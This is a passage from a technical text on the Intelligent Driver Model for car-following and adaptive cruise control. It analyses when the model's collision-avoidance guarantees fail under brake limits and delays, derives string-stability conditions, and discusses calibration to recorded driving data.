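Until 2021 the collision-free claim rested on the argument above and on simulations. In *Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)*, Albeaik, Bayen and colleagues (2021) examined whether the model's equations have a sensible solution. They considered any start in which the follower is behind the leader's rear bumper and neither car is reversing. From such a start, a unique solution exists for a short time, but it can stop being sensible after that.

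The simplest failure is that a stationary car reverses when its gap to the leader is smaller than s₀. At zero speed the acceleration is a·(1 − (s₀/s)²). In their example, with a gap of 1.5 m and an s₀ of 2 m, the follower backs away even though the leader is driving off. With the parameters of Jiang and colleagues, the reverse acceleration would be 2.3 m/s² at this gap and 9 m/s² at a gap of 1 m. From a gap of exactly 2 m, the follower never reverses.

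From a gap of 1 m, with the other settings unchanged, the follower's speed diverges to minus infinity after about 1.06 s. The cause is the speed term, which depends on the magnitude of the speed raised to the fourth power and so reduces the acceleration in reverse as well. Once the car backs up faster than the desired speed, this term pushes it backwards ever harder, and the equations have no solution past the time of divergence. According to Albeaik and colleagues, giving the term the opposite sign in reverse does not rule out divergence.

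Any set of parameters makes a stationary car reverse if its gap to the car ahead is less than s₀. The general proof of divergence covers more than one set of parameters, but it requires a desired speed below s₀/(1.01·T), which is about 1.2 m/s for a minimum gap of 2 m and a time gap of 1.6 s. The plotted examples use a desired speed of 1 m/s. The proof therefore doesn't cover motorway cruise control at 120 km/h.

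Bad starting states are fairly common in practice. Albeaik and colleagues name lane changes and on-ramps as sources. Such states also arise when a training program places cars at random or a fallback controller takes over at a gap of 1.5 m.

Jin found that an IDM car can also reverse at the end of an ordinary stop. Near standstill the equations behave like a damped spring, and the car overshoots s₀ and rolls back if T² is less than 2s₀/a. With the 2000 parameters, T² is 2.56 and 2s₀/a is 5.48, so the car rolls back, but the movement is small because each swing is about 5% of the one before. With the parameters of Jiang and colleagues, the values are 2.25 and 1.33, so the car does not roll back near standstill. Setting negative speeds to zero prevents the reversal.

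### The lower bound on the gap

Albeaik and colleagues also prove that the gap stays above zero. Their theorem requires all of the following:

- The gap is positive at the start, and neither car is moving backwards.
- The leader never reverses, and its acceleration is bounded.
- The solution exists for the whole period in question, which the divergence examples show is not automatic.
- The follower gets exactly the acceleration that the formula gives, at once, however large it is.
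- Time is continuous, and the follower knows the gap and both speeds exactly.

The proof throws away most of the formula. While the follower is closing, its desired gap is at least s₀, so its braking term is at least a·(s₀/s)². This works like a spring that gets stiffer without limit as the gap shrinks, and it can absorb any closing speed. Write g for the starting gap and D for a plus the leader's hardest braking. If the follower is closing at the start, an energy calculation gives

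K = D·g + a·s₀²/g + Δv²/2

and the gap in this first approach cannot fall below

(K − √(K² − 4D·a·s₀²)) / (2D)

For the car 50 m from a standing vehicle, D is 3 and K is 350.2, so the theorem guarantees a clearance of 3.4 cm. Stopping the car at that gap with the s₀ term alone would take a deceleration of about 10,000 m/s². A car following the full IDM never comes near that state, because the terms that the proof discards slow it down much earlier. But the result does not cover a car with real brakes, and the clearance is no use as a design margin.

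When the cars close in again after matching speeds, Albeaik and colleagues give a minimum gap of √(a·s₀²/D). But if the speeds match at a gap g, their proof only shows that the gap stays at or above a·s₀²/(D·g), which is smaller than the published value whenever g is larger than that value. With the parameters of Jiang and colleagues, a leader that can brake at 8 m/s², and speeds that match at a gap of 50 m, the published bound is 1.04 m and the bound from the proof is 2 cm. The gap still cannot reach zero in finite time, so the conclusion that the cars do not collide holds.

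### Repaired versions

Albeaik and colleagues compare several ways to stop the car from reversing. They object to the usual practice of clipping bad values in the simulator's code, because the clipped simulation no longer matches any model that anyone has analysed.

One version holds the car at zero speed whenever the calculated speed is negative, but keeps updating the calculated speed. The car can't start until that speed climbs back to zero, so it stays still for too long. In one example with an s₀ of 2 m, the car had fallen about 8.5 m behind by the time both cars were moving.

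Another version of the model limits braking, which ensures that a solution always exists but allows the follower to drive through the leader. In the example, a car at 5 m/s is 1.5 m from the leader and can brake at only 1 m/s², when it needs more than 8. Albeaik and colleagues call this physically unreasonable. The crash itself is realistic, though. The fault is that the equations continue as if the cars had not collided, so a simulator with limited braking needs its own collision check.

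The max in the desired gap prevents phantom braking behind a faster leader, but a standing car closer than s₀ to its leader still gets a negative acceleration.

A smoother repair multiplies the braking term by a factor that rises from 0 at standstill to 1 at a low speed, 0.1 m/s in the paper's examples. The speed can then never become negative, but the proof requires a leader that always moves at some minimum speed. Behind a standing car, the follower's acceleration at zero speed is +a whatever the gap, so it creeps forward, which is undesirable in a queue. Starting 2 m away, it would be about 1 m away after 20 s and 0.5 m away after a minute.

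The simplest version also suits a cruise controller best. It sets the acceleration to zero when the car is standing and the gap is below s₀, and uses the original formula otherwise. This makes the acceleration discontinuous, but Albeaik and colleagues prove that the lower bound on the gap still holds and that a unique solution exists for any length of time, provided that the leader stands still in only finitely many intervals. McCreesh and colleagues combine this rule with the Improved IDM.

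The result extends to a line of cars. The second car never reverses, so it meets the conditions required of the third car's leader, and the same argument applies to each car behind it.

### Limited brakes

Suppose the car 50 m from the standing vehicle has a cruise controller that can brake at no more than 2.8 m/s². From 20 m/s, it needs 400/5.6 = 71 m to stop. Even braking at this limit the whole way, it hits the standing vehicle at about 11 m/s, or 39 km/h. The IDM's computed deceleration of 12.9 m/s² exceeds the limit, and no other formula could prevent the collision either.

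The braking argument still holds under a deceleration limit if b_k is below the limit when the approach begins and the formula then brakes hard enough to keep it there. With the parameters of Jiang and colleagues, the IDM gives a deceleration above 4.5 m/s² at any speed up to v₀ when b_k is 2.8 m/s². The car therefore brakes at its limit of 2.8 m/s², and b_k cannot rise above that value. So the same car, with the same limit, stops safely if it detects the obstacle from 75 m instead of 50 m. If the limit is close to b, the margin between the IDM's deceleration and the limit disappears, because the free-road part of the formula partly cancels the braking, and b_k can drift slightly above b.

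Sensor range matters in the same way. Jin notes that with the 2000 parameters, a car at 120 km/h starts to brake more than 1,000 m from a standing vehicle, whereas a normal stop takes 366 m, including a reaction time of 1 s. He counts this as a fault because human drivers don't brake that early and traffic signals are not timed for it. The braking at 1,000 m is only 0.23 m/s², but the gentle stop depends on starting that early. If the sensor first detects the standing car at 200 m, the formula immediately gives a deceleration of 5.7 m/s², which is above the ISO limit. Stopping within 200 m requires only b_k = 2.8 m/s², so a car limited to 5 m/s² can still stop in time.

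Other models lose their guarantees in the same way. Newell's simplified car-following model, which sets speed directly from the gap, has been proven to keep cars from getting too close. But when Jin added a braking limit of 2 m/s² and let a car approach a standing one at 30 m/s, it drove through the standing car. Keeping the guarantee would have required braking at 9.4 m/s². A sequel with the same title, *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors* (2025), proposes a replacement designed to respect limits on acceleration and braking. It uses an extended Newell model for normal driving and, when needed, a separate braking law based on how the leader is expected to brake.

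### Delay

During a delay the car keeps its old speed, so at 20 m/s it travels 10 m in half a second. The table gives the distance needed to stop from that speed under different limits. The 1.5 s is the total delay that Shladover and colleagues gave for a quick ACC car.

| Braking limit | No delay | 0.5 s delay | 1.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 m/s² | 71 m | 81 m | 101 m |
| 5 m/s² | 40 m | 50 m | 70 m |
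| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 35 m | 55 m |

In the 50 m example, a car that can brake at no more than 5 m/s² avoids a collision only if the delay is at most half a second. With a delay of 1.5 s, the car crashes even if it can brake at 8 m/s².

A reaction delay can also cause a crash when the lead car brakes gently. In *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models*, Treiber, Kesting and Helbing simulated 100 IDM cars behind a lead car that slowed from 15.3 to 14.0 m/s at 0.7 m/s². The IDM cars had a time-gap setting of 1.5 s and reacted to delayed values of the gap, their own speed and the speed difference. The disturbance died out for delays up to 0.8 s. For longer delays it grew from car to car, and beyond a second threshold cars collided. Some collisions came directly from late braking and others from the growing oscillation, which a test with one follower can miss. According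 to the paper, the IDM and similar models produce crashes at a realistic human reaction time of about 1 s.

The cars in that study already compensated for the delay by estimating the present gap, assuming a constant speed difference, and their own present speed, assuming constant acceleration. When each car also reacted to the five cars ahead, collisions began only at delays above 1.8 s, longer than the cars' 1.68 s time gap. Radio data from vehicles further ahead can serve the same purpose in CACC as long as the messages keep arriving.

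*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025), a study of what a remotely driven car should do when it loses its connection, builds both limits into the IDM by capping the braking and using a buffer to delay each commanded acceleration by a fixed time. This small change to the code makes simulated collisions meaningful.

### Time steps

A long time step adds a further delay of about half its length. The update scheme also matters, and the best one depends on the purpose of the simulation. Jin defends the scheme in the simulator of Jiang and colleagues, which moves each car by its new speed. He cites his earlier proof that moving the car by its old speed can cause a collision with a stopped leader even if the underlying model has none, and he calls the new-speed update the only physically meaningful one for models that guarantee collision avoidance. The new-speed update is therefore a good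 choice for preserving a collision-avoidance theorem in discrete time. The ballistic update is better for predicting whether a real car will stop in time, because the new-speed update makes a braking car stop in too short a distance.

Published accuracy figures for these schemes don't apply close to a crash. Treiber and Kanagaraj note that the mathematical condition those figures depend on fails as the gap goes to zero, and that one can only check after a run whether it avoided that region.

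### Cut-ins

When a car cuts in, the gap changes abruptly, and the theorem of Albeaik and colleagues applies again from the new gap. Any positive gap is enough if braking is unlimited, but with real brakes, avoiding a collision depends on the gap and speeds just after the cut-in. Suppose a car at 15 m/s enters 8 m ahead of one at 25 m/s. Even if the new leader doesn't brake, the car behind needs to decelerate at 100/16 = 6.25 m/s² to avoid a collision, so a cruise controller limited to 5 m/s² would crash.

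The ACC version of the IDM reacts more softly to cut-ins, which reduces the remaining margin when a collision is avoidable. Neither version controls the gap the other driver leaves, so a test should report cut-ins that require braking beyond the limit separately from those the controller could have handled. Otherwise, the crash rate depends mainly on how aggressively the simulated drivers change lanes.

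### Claims of safety and added rules

Published papers contradict each other on whether the IDM always avoids collisions. *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) states that the IDM "theoretically guarantees collision-free behavior", but lists a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s² among its settings. If the simulator enforces that limit, the guarantee fails, because a car at 20 m/s needs at least 40 m to stop and will hit a stationary car that is closer than that. Zhou and colleagues correctly call the model collision-free only as long as the situation does not exceed the physical limits of braking.

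Jang, Remer and colleagues (2018) write in *Simulation to Scaled City* that car-following models are "not inherently collision-free". They trained automated vehicles to lead other cars onto a roundabout and simulated the human-controlled cars with SUMO's IDM plus a safe-following rule, which forbids any speed that might lead to a crash if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. Rare crashes still occurred where traffic merged, which they attribute to uncertainty in the merging behaviour.

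Such a rule checks whether the car could still stop with the brakes and reaction time it has, which the IDM does not check. For the car 50 m from a standing vehicle, with 5 m/s² of braking and no delay, the highest safe speed is √(2 × 5 × 50) = 22.4 m/s, so the rule allows 20 m/s. With a delay of 1 s, the limit drops to 17.9 m/s, and the rule would have slowed the car earlier. The later section on safety filters covers rules of this type.

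Avoiding collisions is also a weak test of safety. Jiang and colleagues tested the plain IDM with unlimited brakes and no delay, yet with ten following cars it still averaged 201.6 counts of a time to collision under 4 s and 78.7 under 1.5 s. With twenty cars, it averaged 355.9 and 194.2. *Argus* (2025), a safety framework for automated driving systems, similarly reports that the IDM produces realistic traffic flow but is of limited use for hazard mitigation.

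### Formal verification

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with software that checks every step, that a system can never reach a forbidden state. Researchers have mostly applied it to driving rules other than the IDM. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verifies Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for minimum safe distances. *Learning a Safety Verifiable Adaptive Cruise Controller from Human Driving Data* (2019) checks a learned controller by reachability analysis. At each time step, the software computes a set containing every state the cars could be in and tests whether any of them is a collision. The set deliberately includes some states the cars could not reach, so finding no collision guarantees that none can occur, but finding one may be a false alarm. Simulation tests only the runs that someone chooses. There seems to be no published formal verification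 of the IDM with capped braking and a delay, which is the case that a fallback controller needs.

A builder can do this calculation because, without a delay, the state consists of only three numbers: the gap and the two speeds. A grid with speeds up to 40 m/s in steps of 0.5 m/s and gaps up to 200 m in steps of 0.5 m has about 2.6 million points. The builder first marks every state with no gap left as unsafe. The builder then marks every state that leads to an unsafe state after one time step with capped IDM braking and the leader braking as hard as possible, and repeats this until no new states appear. The IDM can take over from any unmarked state. Each step of delay adds one more number to the state, a braking command that has not yet taken effect. The calculation doesn't check states between grid points, so the resulting map can help choose when to hand over control but doesn't prove that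 the IDM will avoid a collision.

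## Checking whether a line of cars damps disturbances

Suppose a line of IDM cars with the parameters published in 2000 follows a leader whose speed varies by 0.5 m/s either side of 10 m/s every 45 s. Each car's speed then swings about 3% more than that of the car ahead. The swing is 0.7 m/s at the tenth car and 2.4 m/s at the fiftieth. By the hundredth it would exceed the average speed of 10 m/s, so cars there come to a stop.

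Each car in this line avoids a collision by slowing a little more than its leader did, which makes the wave grow. Collision checks don't detect this because they measure gaps, and the gaps here are large enough. String stability has to be checked separately, by comparing each car's speed changes with those of the car ahead.

### From a driving rule to a condition

Any rule that uses only the gap and the two speeds can be written as an acceleration f(s, v, v_lead). Close to steady following, small deviations have proportional effects, so three slopes describe the rule:

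- f_s is the extra acceleration for each extra metre of gap.
- f_v is the change in acceleration for each extra m/s of the car's own speed.
- f_lead is the extra acceleration for each extra m/s of the leader's speed.

In a sensible rule f_s and f_lead are positive and f_v is negative. Write y for the deviation of the gap from its equilibrium value, u for the deviation of the follower's speed and w for that of the leader's. Then

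dy/dt = w − u

du/dt = f_s·y + f_v·u + f_lead·w

If the leader holds its speed, w is zero and the two equations combine into the equation of a spring with stiffness f_s and friction −f_v. The follower always settles back to its equilibrium gap, which is called local stability, though it may swing past that gap a few times if f_v² is less than 4f_s. Monteil, Bouroche and Leith show in *L2 and L∞ stability analysis of heterogeneous traffic* that any finite line of such cars also settles eventually, but a wave can still grow as it passes from car to car toward the back.

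To see whether it does, let the leader's speed vary as a sine wave with angular frequency ω, which is 2π divided by the period. The follower's speed varies at the same frequency, and the transfer function G gives the ratio of the follower's wave to the leader's. Replacing each time derivative by iω and eliminating y gives

G = (f_s + iω·f_lead) / (f_s − ω² − iω·f_v)

The follower damps the wave if the size of G is below 1. Squaring the sizes of the numerator and denominator, that means

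f_s² + ω²·f_lead² ≤ (f_s − ω²)² + ω²·f_v²

Cancelling f_s² and dividing by ω² leaves

f_v² − f_lead² + ω² ≥ 2f_s

The ω² on the left helps, and it helps least for slow waves. Chen and Bai (2023), in *A Sigmoid-based car-following model to improve acceleration stability in traffic oscillation*, make the same point about their own variant of the IDM. A rule that damps waves of every length must therefore satisfy

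**f_v² − f_lead² ≥ 2f_s**

A strong pull towards the right gap, f_s, makes string stability harder to achieve. When the leader slows for a while, the gap shrinks, and a follower that restores it has to drive slower than the leader did.

Some papers write the rule as a function of the gap, the follower's speed and the speed difference. The slope with respect to the follower's speed is then smaller, because it holds the speed difference fixed. Monteil and colleagues use that form with an equivalent condition, but putting their slopes into the formula above makes nearly every rule look unstable.

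### The three slopes of the IDM

Differentiating the IDM formula at the equilibrium gap s_e gives

f_s = 2a(s₀ + vT)² / s_e³

f_lead = v(s₀ + vT)·√(a/b) / s_e²

f_v = −f_lead − 2aT(s₀ + vT)/s_e² − aδv^(δ−1)/v₀^δ

As the speed goes to zero, s_e becomes s₀ and f_lead vanishes. What remains is f_s = 2a/s₀ and f_v = −2aT/s₀, and the condition becomes 4a²T²/s₀² ≥ 4a/s₀, or

a ≥ s₀/T²

With the 2000 parameters the threshold is 2/1.6² = 0.78 m/s². The model uses a = 0.73, so a slow line is just unstable. With those of Jiang and colleagues it is 2/1.5² = 0.89 m/s² against a = 3, so a slow line is comfortably stable. At 10 m/s the verdicts are the same:

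| At 10 m/s | Treiber and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium gap | 18.1 m | 17.1 m |
| f_s | 0.080 | 0.349 |
| f_lead | 0.364 | 0.715 |
| f_v | −0.495 | −1.249 |
| f_v² − f_lead² | 0.113 | 1.050 |
| 2f_s | 0.160 | 0.697 |
| Verdict | unstable | stable |

For the 2000 parameters the shortfall is 0.048, so the condition with ω² fails for ω below 0.22 rad/s. Waves with periods longer than 29 s therefore grow, and those with shorter periods die out. Growth is greatest at a period of about 45 s, where G is 1.032.

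Satisfying the low-speed formula does not guarantee that the line damps waves at every speed. The next table gives the smallest a that does so at each speed, with the other parameters unchanged. The middle row uses the highway values T = 1.0 s and b = 1.5 m/s². *Theoretical conditions for restricting secondary jams in jam-absorption driving scenarios* (Nishi, 2019) found that, with these values, the line is stable only at 20.13 m/s and above.

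| Parameter set | a in use | near 0 m/s | 10 m/s | 20 m/s | 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treiber and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.78 | 1.33 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Nishi | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.57 | 1.01 | 0.56 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 3.0 | 0.89 | 1.55 | 1.14 | 0.65 |

Raising a from 0.73 to 0.80 in the 2000 parameter set satisfies a ≥ s₀/T², but the line still amplifies waves at 10 m/s. All three sets pass at 25 m/s. Near the desired speed, the IDM keeps overlong gaps, so each car responds only weakly to the one ahead. A controller can therefore pass a test at motorway speed and still amplify waves in a queue.

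### What each parameter does

A larger a makes the line more stable, and a is the most useful setting because changing it doesn't affect the equilibrium gap. Treiber and colleagues note that a and b don't affect the relation between flow and density, so stability can be tuned almost independently of capacity. Zhou and colleagues advise that with a above 1.5 m/s², the IDM is stable for nearly all plausible values of the other parameters. This rule works well for long time gaps, but with a 2 m minimum gap it fails near standstill for any T below 1.15 s.

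A larger T also stabilises the line, but it reduces road capacity. This trade-off is the central difficulty of using a plain IDM for cooperative cruise control. At T = 0.6 s, the low-speed threshold for a is 5.6 m/s², more than ordinary cars can deliver. With a = 3 m/s², the shortest T that meets the stability condition is 0.82 s.

A larger b reduces stability, except in the standstill limit, where b drops out. Otherwise b appears only in f_lead, and a larger b makes f_lead smaller. This shrinks the left side of the condition, since f_v contains f_lead too. For the 2000 parameters at 10 m/s, lowering b from 1.67 to 1.0 m/s² cuts the smallest stable a from 1.33 to 0.92. The literature disagrees on the effect. The 2000 paper also reports that a larger b reduces stability, as does Nishi, who varied b from 1 to 2 m/s² and saw the critical speed rise, but Zhou and colleagues write that a larger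 b improves stability.

Reducing s₀ lowers the threshold proportionally near standstill but only slightly at speed. Halving s₀ to 1 m lowers the threshold at 10 m/s from 1.33 to 1.21 m/s².

Published values from traffic studies often lie on the unstable side on purpose, because the modellers wanted stop-and-go waves.

Radio data offers a way out of the conflict between short gaps and stability. Suppose the follower adds k times the leader's acceleration to its own. The same derivation then gives, for k up to 1,

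f_v² − f_lead² ≥ 2f_s(1 − k)

With the 2000 parameters at 10 m/s, k = 0.3 is enough to damp disturbances. With a = 3 m/s² and T = 0.6 s near standstill, k must be at least 0.46. This assumes that messages arrive instantly. When messages stop, k drops to zero and the original condition applies again.

### Mixed lines

A line of cars can still damp a disturbance that one car amplifies if the cars behind it damp it enough. Monteil and colleagues give an example of 30 different IDM cars in which 8 amplified the disturbance but it still shrank overall. This overall damping is often called head-to-tail string stability. Others call it weak string stability, a term that *Suppressing secondary shock waves in jam-absorption driving via string-stable support vehicles* (2025) avoids because its meaning varies between papers.

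Monteil and colleagues then made some of the 30 cars automated and tuned those cars' a, b and T to damp waves while staying close to the way their owners drive. They ran 25 random line-ups with 0, 10, 20 and 30% automated cars. Each increase reduced the disturbance, but it shrank from the front of the line to the back only at 30%. The optimiser raised a and T and lowered b, sometimes to the set limits of T = 3 s and b = 0.3 m/s². A three-second gap gives other drivers room to cut in, which the single-lane simulation could not show.

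They also warn that tuning against a few neighbours can mislead, because a car may cancel its leader's amplification while the line as a whole stays unstable.

### What delay does to the condition

Everything so far assumes that the car responds at once. If its whole response comes τ seconds late, the condition becomes

f_v² − f_lead² + ω² ≥ 2f_s·cos(ωτ) − 2ω·f_v·sin(ωτ)

for every ω. For very slow waves this is the old condition, so delay does not rescue a line that already fails. It adds a new way to fail, at medium frequencies, through the last term. That term grows with the size of f_v, which is the quantity that a large a increases.

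Without delay, the parameters of Jiang and colleagues damp disturbances at every speed, but they tolerate only a short delay τ. At 10 m/s, some waves grow once τ exceeds about 0.57 s, starting with those that have a period of about four seconds. Near standstill the limit is about 0.27 s. At 10 m/s, once τ exceeds about 1.06 s, even one car behind a steady leader oscillates more and more widely. The 1.5 s that Shladover and colleagues gave for a quick ACC car is well above that limit if treated as a pure delay. Jiang and colleagues simulate no such delay, so their results provide little evidence about string stability on a real car.

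A controller with a long delay therefore needs a longer *T*, a prediction of the present state from old measurements, or data from cars further ahead, because raising *a* alone is not enough.

Real brakes and engines also approach the commanded acceleration gradually. *Experimental study and modeling of the lower-level controller of automated vehicle* (2022) includes the delay and the car's lower-level controller, the software that turns a commanded acceleration into throttle and brake. The one-line inequality then becomes a requirement that a polynomial with terms up to ω¹⁰ be positive at every frequency. In practice, one computes G on a fine grid of frequencies and finds the largest value.

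*Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (2019) finds that simpler rules, built to hold a constant time gap, satisfy the condition for all parameters, whereas the IDM does so only for some. This result also assumes cars without delay. Production ACC cars have amplified disturbances in road tests, as the section on real cars describes.

### Linear, convective and nonlinear instability

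The condition concerns linear instability, in which even a tiny disturbance grows. Two further distinctions matter when reading traffic papers.

An instability is convective if the growing wave travels away, so that any fixed place on the road eventually calms down. In an absolute instability, the disturbance eventually spreads over the whole road. *Three-phase traffic theory and two-phase models with a fundamental diagram* (2010) uses this distinction to explain why traffic right at an on-ramp can flow steadily while jams form further upstream. With the 2000 parameters, congested traffic is always linearly unstable, but Treiber and colleagues call it convectively stable below 1,050 vehicles an hour. Convective stability is not enough for a cruise controller, because the wave still passes through the cars behind after it leaves the ramp.

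Nonlinear instability means that small disturbances die out while large ones grow. Monteil and colleagues simulated IDM cars with a = 1.55 m/s², T = 0.8 s and b = 1.7 m/s² at half their desired speed of 33 m/s, where the stability condition just holds. When the first car braked at 5 or 7 m/s² for five seconds, the disturbance grew down the line, and in the harsher case the cars behind stopped completely. Hard braking slows the line to speeds at which it is unstable, because stability at low speed requires a to be at least s₀/T², which is 3.1 m/s² here, twice the value used. The simulation allowed negative speeds, which makes the harsher run less trustworthy, but the mechanism does not depend on negative speeds.

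The linear condition should therefore hold at every speed the cars may pass through, and not only at the speed where they cruise.

### Real waves grow differently

*Traffic experiment reveals the nature of car-following* (2014) describes an experiment on 19 January 2013 in which 25 cars drove in single file along a 3.2 km stretch of suburban road in Hefei, China. The first driver held a set speed and the others drove as they normally would, without overtaking. According to the published version, GPS receivers recorded every car's position to within 1 m and its speed to within 1 km/h, ten times a second.

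Waves appeared even though the leader caused little disturbance. In most runs the speeds of the cars at the back varied by more than 20 km/h, and behind a leader at 7 km/h those cars sometimes had to stop. The researchers plotted the standard deviation of each car's speed against its place in line. The curve was almost straight behind a slow leader, but behind faster ones it was concave, rising steeply over the first cars and then flattening.

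The IDM instead predicts a convex curve at the start. When each car multiplies the disturbance by the same factor, the disturbance grows slowly at first and then faster. *Common feature of concave growth pattern of oscillations* (2016) reports this convex growth for traditional car-following models generally, and Zhou and colleagues show that simulated IDM curves don't fit the Hefei data.

Speeds cannot fall below zero or rise without limit, so any growing wave must eventually flatten, and *Theoretical investigation, simulation and empirical analysis of the growth pattern* (2018) cites work in which nonlinear driving produces concave growth once waves are large. This explains the pattern at the back of a long line but not at the front, where the waves are small and the measured curve is already steep. *Empirical analysis and simulation of the evolution concavity of traffic oscillations* (2015)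 also finds concave growth in NGSIM data, the US motorway recordings from which Jiang and colleagues took their data, and *A comparison study on the growth pattern of traffic oscillations* (2018) finds it in another experiment in which drivers were told to follow closely.

The most likely explanation is that drivers add disturbances of their own. If every driver passed on the wave unchanged and added an independent random fluctuation of the same size, the standard deviation would grow with the square root of the car's place in line, which is a concave curve. Zhou and colleagues cite an analysis of the Hefei data that attributes the growth to random variation and the way drivers adapt their speed, and almost none of it to reaction delay. Adding simple noise to the IDM is enough to reproduce the observed pattern, and *Noise-induced stop-and-go traffic dynamics* (2025) studies waves triggered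 by noise.

The choice of test traffic affects how well a controller appears to damp disturbances. Noise-free IDM cars behind a steady leader keep perfect formation even if the line is unstable, because nothing starts a wave. Damping only the leader's disturbance is also easier than damping disturbances in a platoon with human drivers, each of whom adds another.

### The damping ratio

Papers on learned controllers rarely compute G. They usually simulate a platoon and report a damping ratio. Jiang and colleagues square a follower's acceleration at every time step, add up the squares over the run and take the square root. They then divide the result by the same quantity for the lead car. A value below 1 means the follower accelerated and braked less than the leader.

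The measure is easy to compute for any controller, including a neural network with no formula to differentiate. It captures delay, brake limits and nonlinear effects if the simulator models them. But it is a single number for one drive by the lead car, and it gives little weight to slow waves, because acceleration is proportional to frequency for a given swing in speed.

Suppose a line of IDM cars with the unstable 2000 parameters is traveling at 10 m/s behind a leader whose speed swings by 1 m/s with a period of 5 s and by another 1 m/s with a period of 45 s. The 5 s ripple accounts for nearly all of the leader's acceleration, and the cars smooth it out almost at once. The tenth follower's damping ratio is therefore an excellent-looking 0.15, even though the 45 s wave has grown by 37%. The ratio doesn't pass 1 until about the seventieth car, where the slow wave's amplitude has reached 9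 m/s and the cars are close to stopping.

Tests on short platoons can miss instability for the same reason. In an unstable line that Monteil and colleagues simulated, the largest speed deviation first shrank from car to car and started to grow only further back. Nishi simulated lines of 1,000 to 100,000 cars behind a vehicle that slowed down to absorb a jam. That vehicle had to keep a higher speed in longer lines to avoid setting off new jams, and this minimum speed approached the theoretical 20.13 m/s from below as the line grew. Small ring roads can also mislead, because only waves that fit a whole number of times around the ring can persist. Monteil and colleagues give a case in which three cars on a ring settle down although the same cars would amplify waves on an open road.

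Jiang and colleagues report an average damping ratio of 0.667 for the plain IDM with 10 followers and 0.713 with 20. In a stop-and-go test at about 24.5 m/s it was 0.683. All are below 1, as the condition predicts for their parameters. The rise from 10 to 20 cars is odd, because if every car damps the wave, cars further back should have lower ratios and pull the average down. One possible cause is that the simulated cars don't start at their equilibrium gaps, so their accelerations as they settle raise the ratio. The ratio would then partly measure the starting positions, which also matters for comparisons with the learned controllers.

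A better test takes little more computing. It starts every car at its equilibrium gap and varies the leader's speed as a small sine wave, one period at a time, from about 4 s to 2 minutes. It repeats this at several speeds from walking pace to the motorway limit, with the real delay and brake limits included, and records the ratio of each car's speed swing to that of the car ahead. The largest ratio is the number to report. A few runs in which the leader brakes hard, and some with noise added to every car, cover conditions that small sine waves leave out.

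## Calibrating the model and testing it on real cars

Most of the parameter values used so far come from traffic studies. To calibrate the IDM to a particular driver or car, an engineer records the car's speed, its gap and the leader's speed, then searches for the parameters that best reproduce the recording. Calibration makes simulated traffic realistic and lets researchers model production cars whose makers keep the control software secret. It does not by itself produce a good cruise controller, because an IDM fitted to human drivers copies their habits, including those that start traffic waves.

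### Fitting whole trajectories

One way to calibrate the IDM is to compute its acceleration from the recorded state at each instant and compare it with the measured acceleration. Another is to start a simulated IDM car at the recorded gap and speed, let it follow the recorded leader to the end, and compare the simulated gaps with the recorded ones. Treiber and Kesting (2014), in *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models*, tried both on 300 s of driving in a German city and got quite different parameter values.

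| | Matching each acceleration | Matching gaps over the whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Desired speed v₀ | 16.9 m/s | 16.1 m/s |
| Time gap T | 1.02 s | 1.20 s |
| Minimum gap s₀ | 1.56 m | 1.53 m |
| Maximum acceleration a | 0.51 m/s² | 1.39 m/s² |
| Comfortable deceleration b | 1.47 m/s² | 0.65 m/s² |

The estimate of 0.51 m/s² for a is too low for a city driver because of the fitting method. It fits accelerations one instant at a time, and those accelerations come from differences between noisy speed readings, which magnify the noise. Even an IDM with a = 0, which never speeds up or slows down, fits them reasonably well. A search that simulates whole trajectories rejects a = 0 because the car would crash or never move.

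Gaps are a better calibration target than speeds because the leader largely determines the follower's speed in dense traffic. A simulated car with the wrong T still drives at about the right speed, but at the wrong distance. Treiber and Kesting square the logarithm of the ratio between the simulated and recorded gaps, so an error of 2 m counts for more at 5 m than at 50 m. When a car cuts in or the leader changes lane, the recorded gap jumps, and they add the same jump to the simulated gap.

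He, Montanino and colleagues (2021), in *Physics-augmented models to simulate commercial adaptive cruise control (ACC) systems*, compared six error measures on cars driving under ACC. The sum of the normalised errors in gap, speed and acceleration worked best for accuracy and for avoiding collisions when they reused the parameters on another run. Among single measures, they also preferred gap to speed.

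### What the recording has to contain

One reading a second is enough to calibrate the model. When Treiber and Kesting thinned their data from ten readings a second to one, T rose from 1.20 to 1.22 s and the average gap error rose from 17.4% to 17.7%. With one reading every 5 s, T fell to 0.87 s and the error rose to 32%. Smoothing the data first made little difference.

Zhou and colleagues recommend at least 300 s of data, but the driving situations in a recording matter more than its length. Treiber and Kesting obtained a well-defined fit from a 52 s trace of one car that accelerated freely, cruised, approached a standing vehicle, followed another car and stopped. When they cut the free acceleration and the approach from the start of this trace, they could find only lower limits for v₀ and a. A separate recording of congested city traffic contained no cruising and hardly any approaches,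 and the best fit for v₀ was about 1,000 km/h. This value is harmless unless it is used on an open road. When Treiber and Kesting fixed v₀ and b in advance, T, s₀ and a barely changed, so an engineer can do the same when the data lack the situations that determine v₀ and b.

If there is only time to calibrate a few parameters, T should come first. Zhou and colleagues cite a sensitivity analysis by Punzo and colleagues in which T explained most of the variation in how well the IDM fitted, followed by the exponent δ and the maximum acceleration a. Fixing the less influential parameters made calibration faster with similar accuracy.

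Even a good fit leaves sizeable errors. *Calibrating the Local and Platoon Dynamics of Car-following Models* (2016) reports errors of 8.3 to 12.5% for single followers in the NGSIM motorway data and 12.8 to 32.4% when one set of parameters covered several drivers in a line. Some of its fits also gave a negative time gap T. Treiber and Kesting found the same problem in data from a driver who closed up on the leader while accelerating, probably to prepare a lane change. The remedy is to remove such episodes from the data, because no IDM parameters describe them.

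### The IDM on an Infiniti M56

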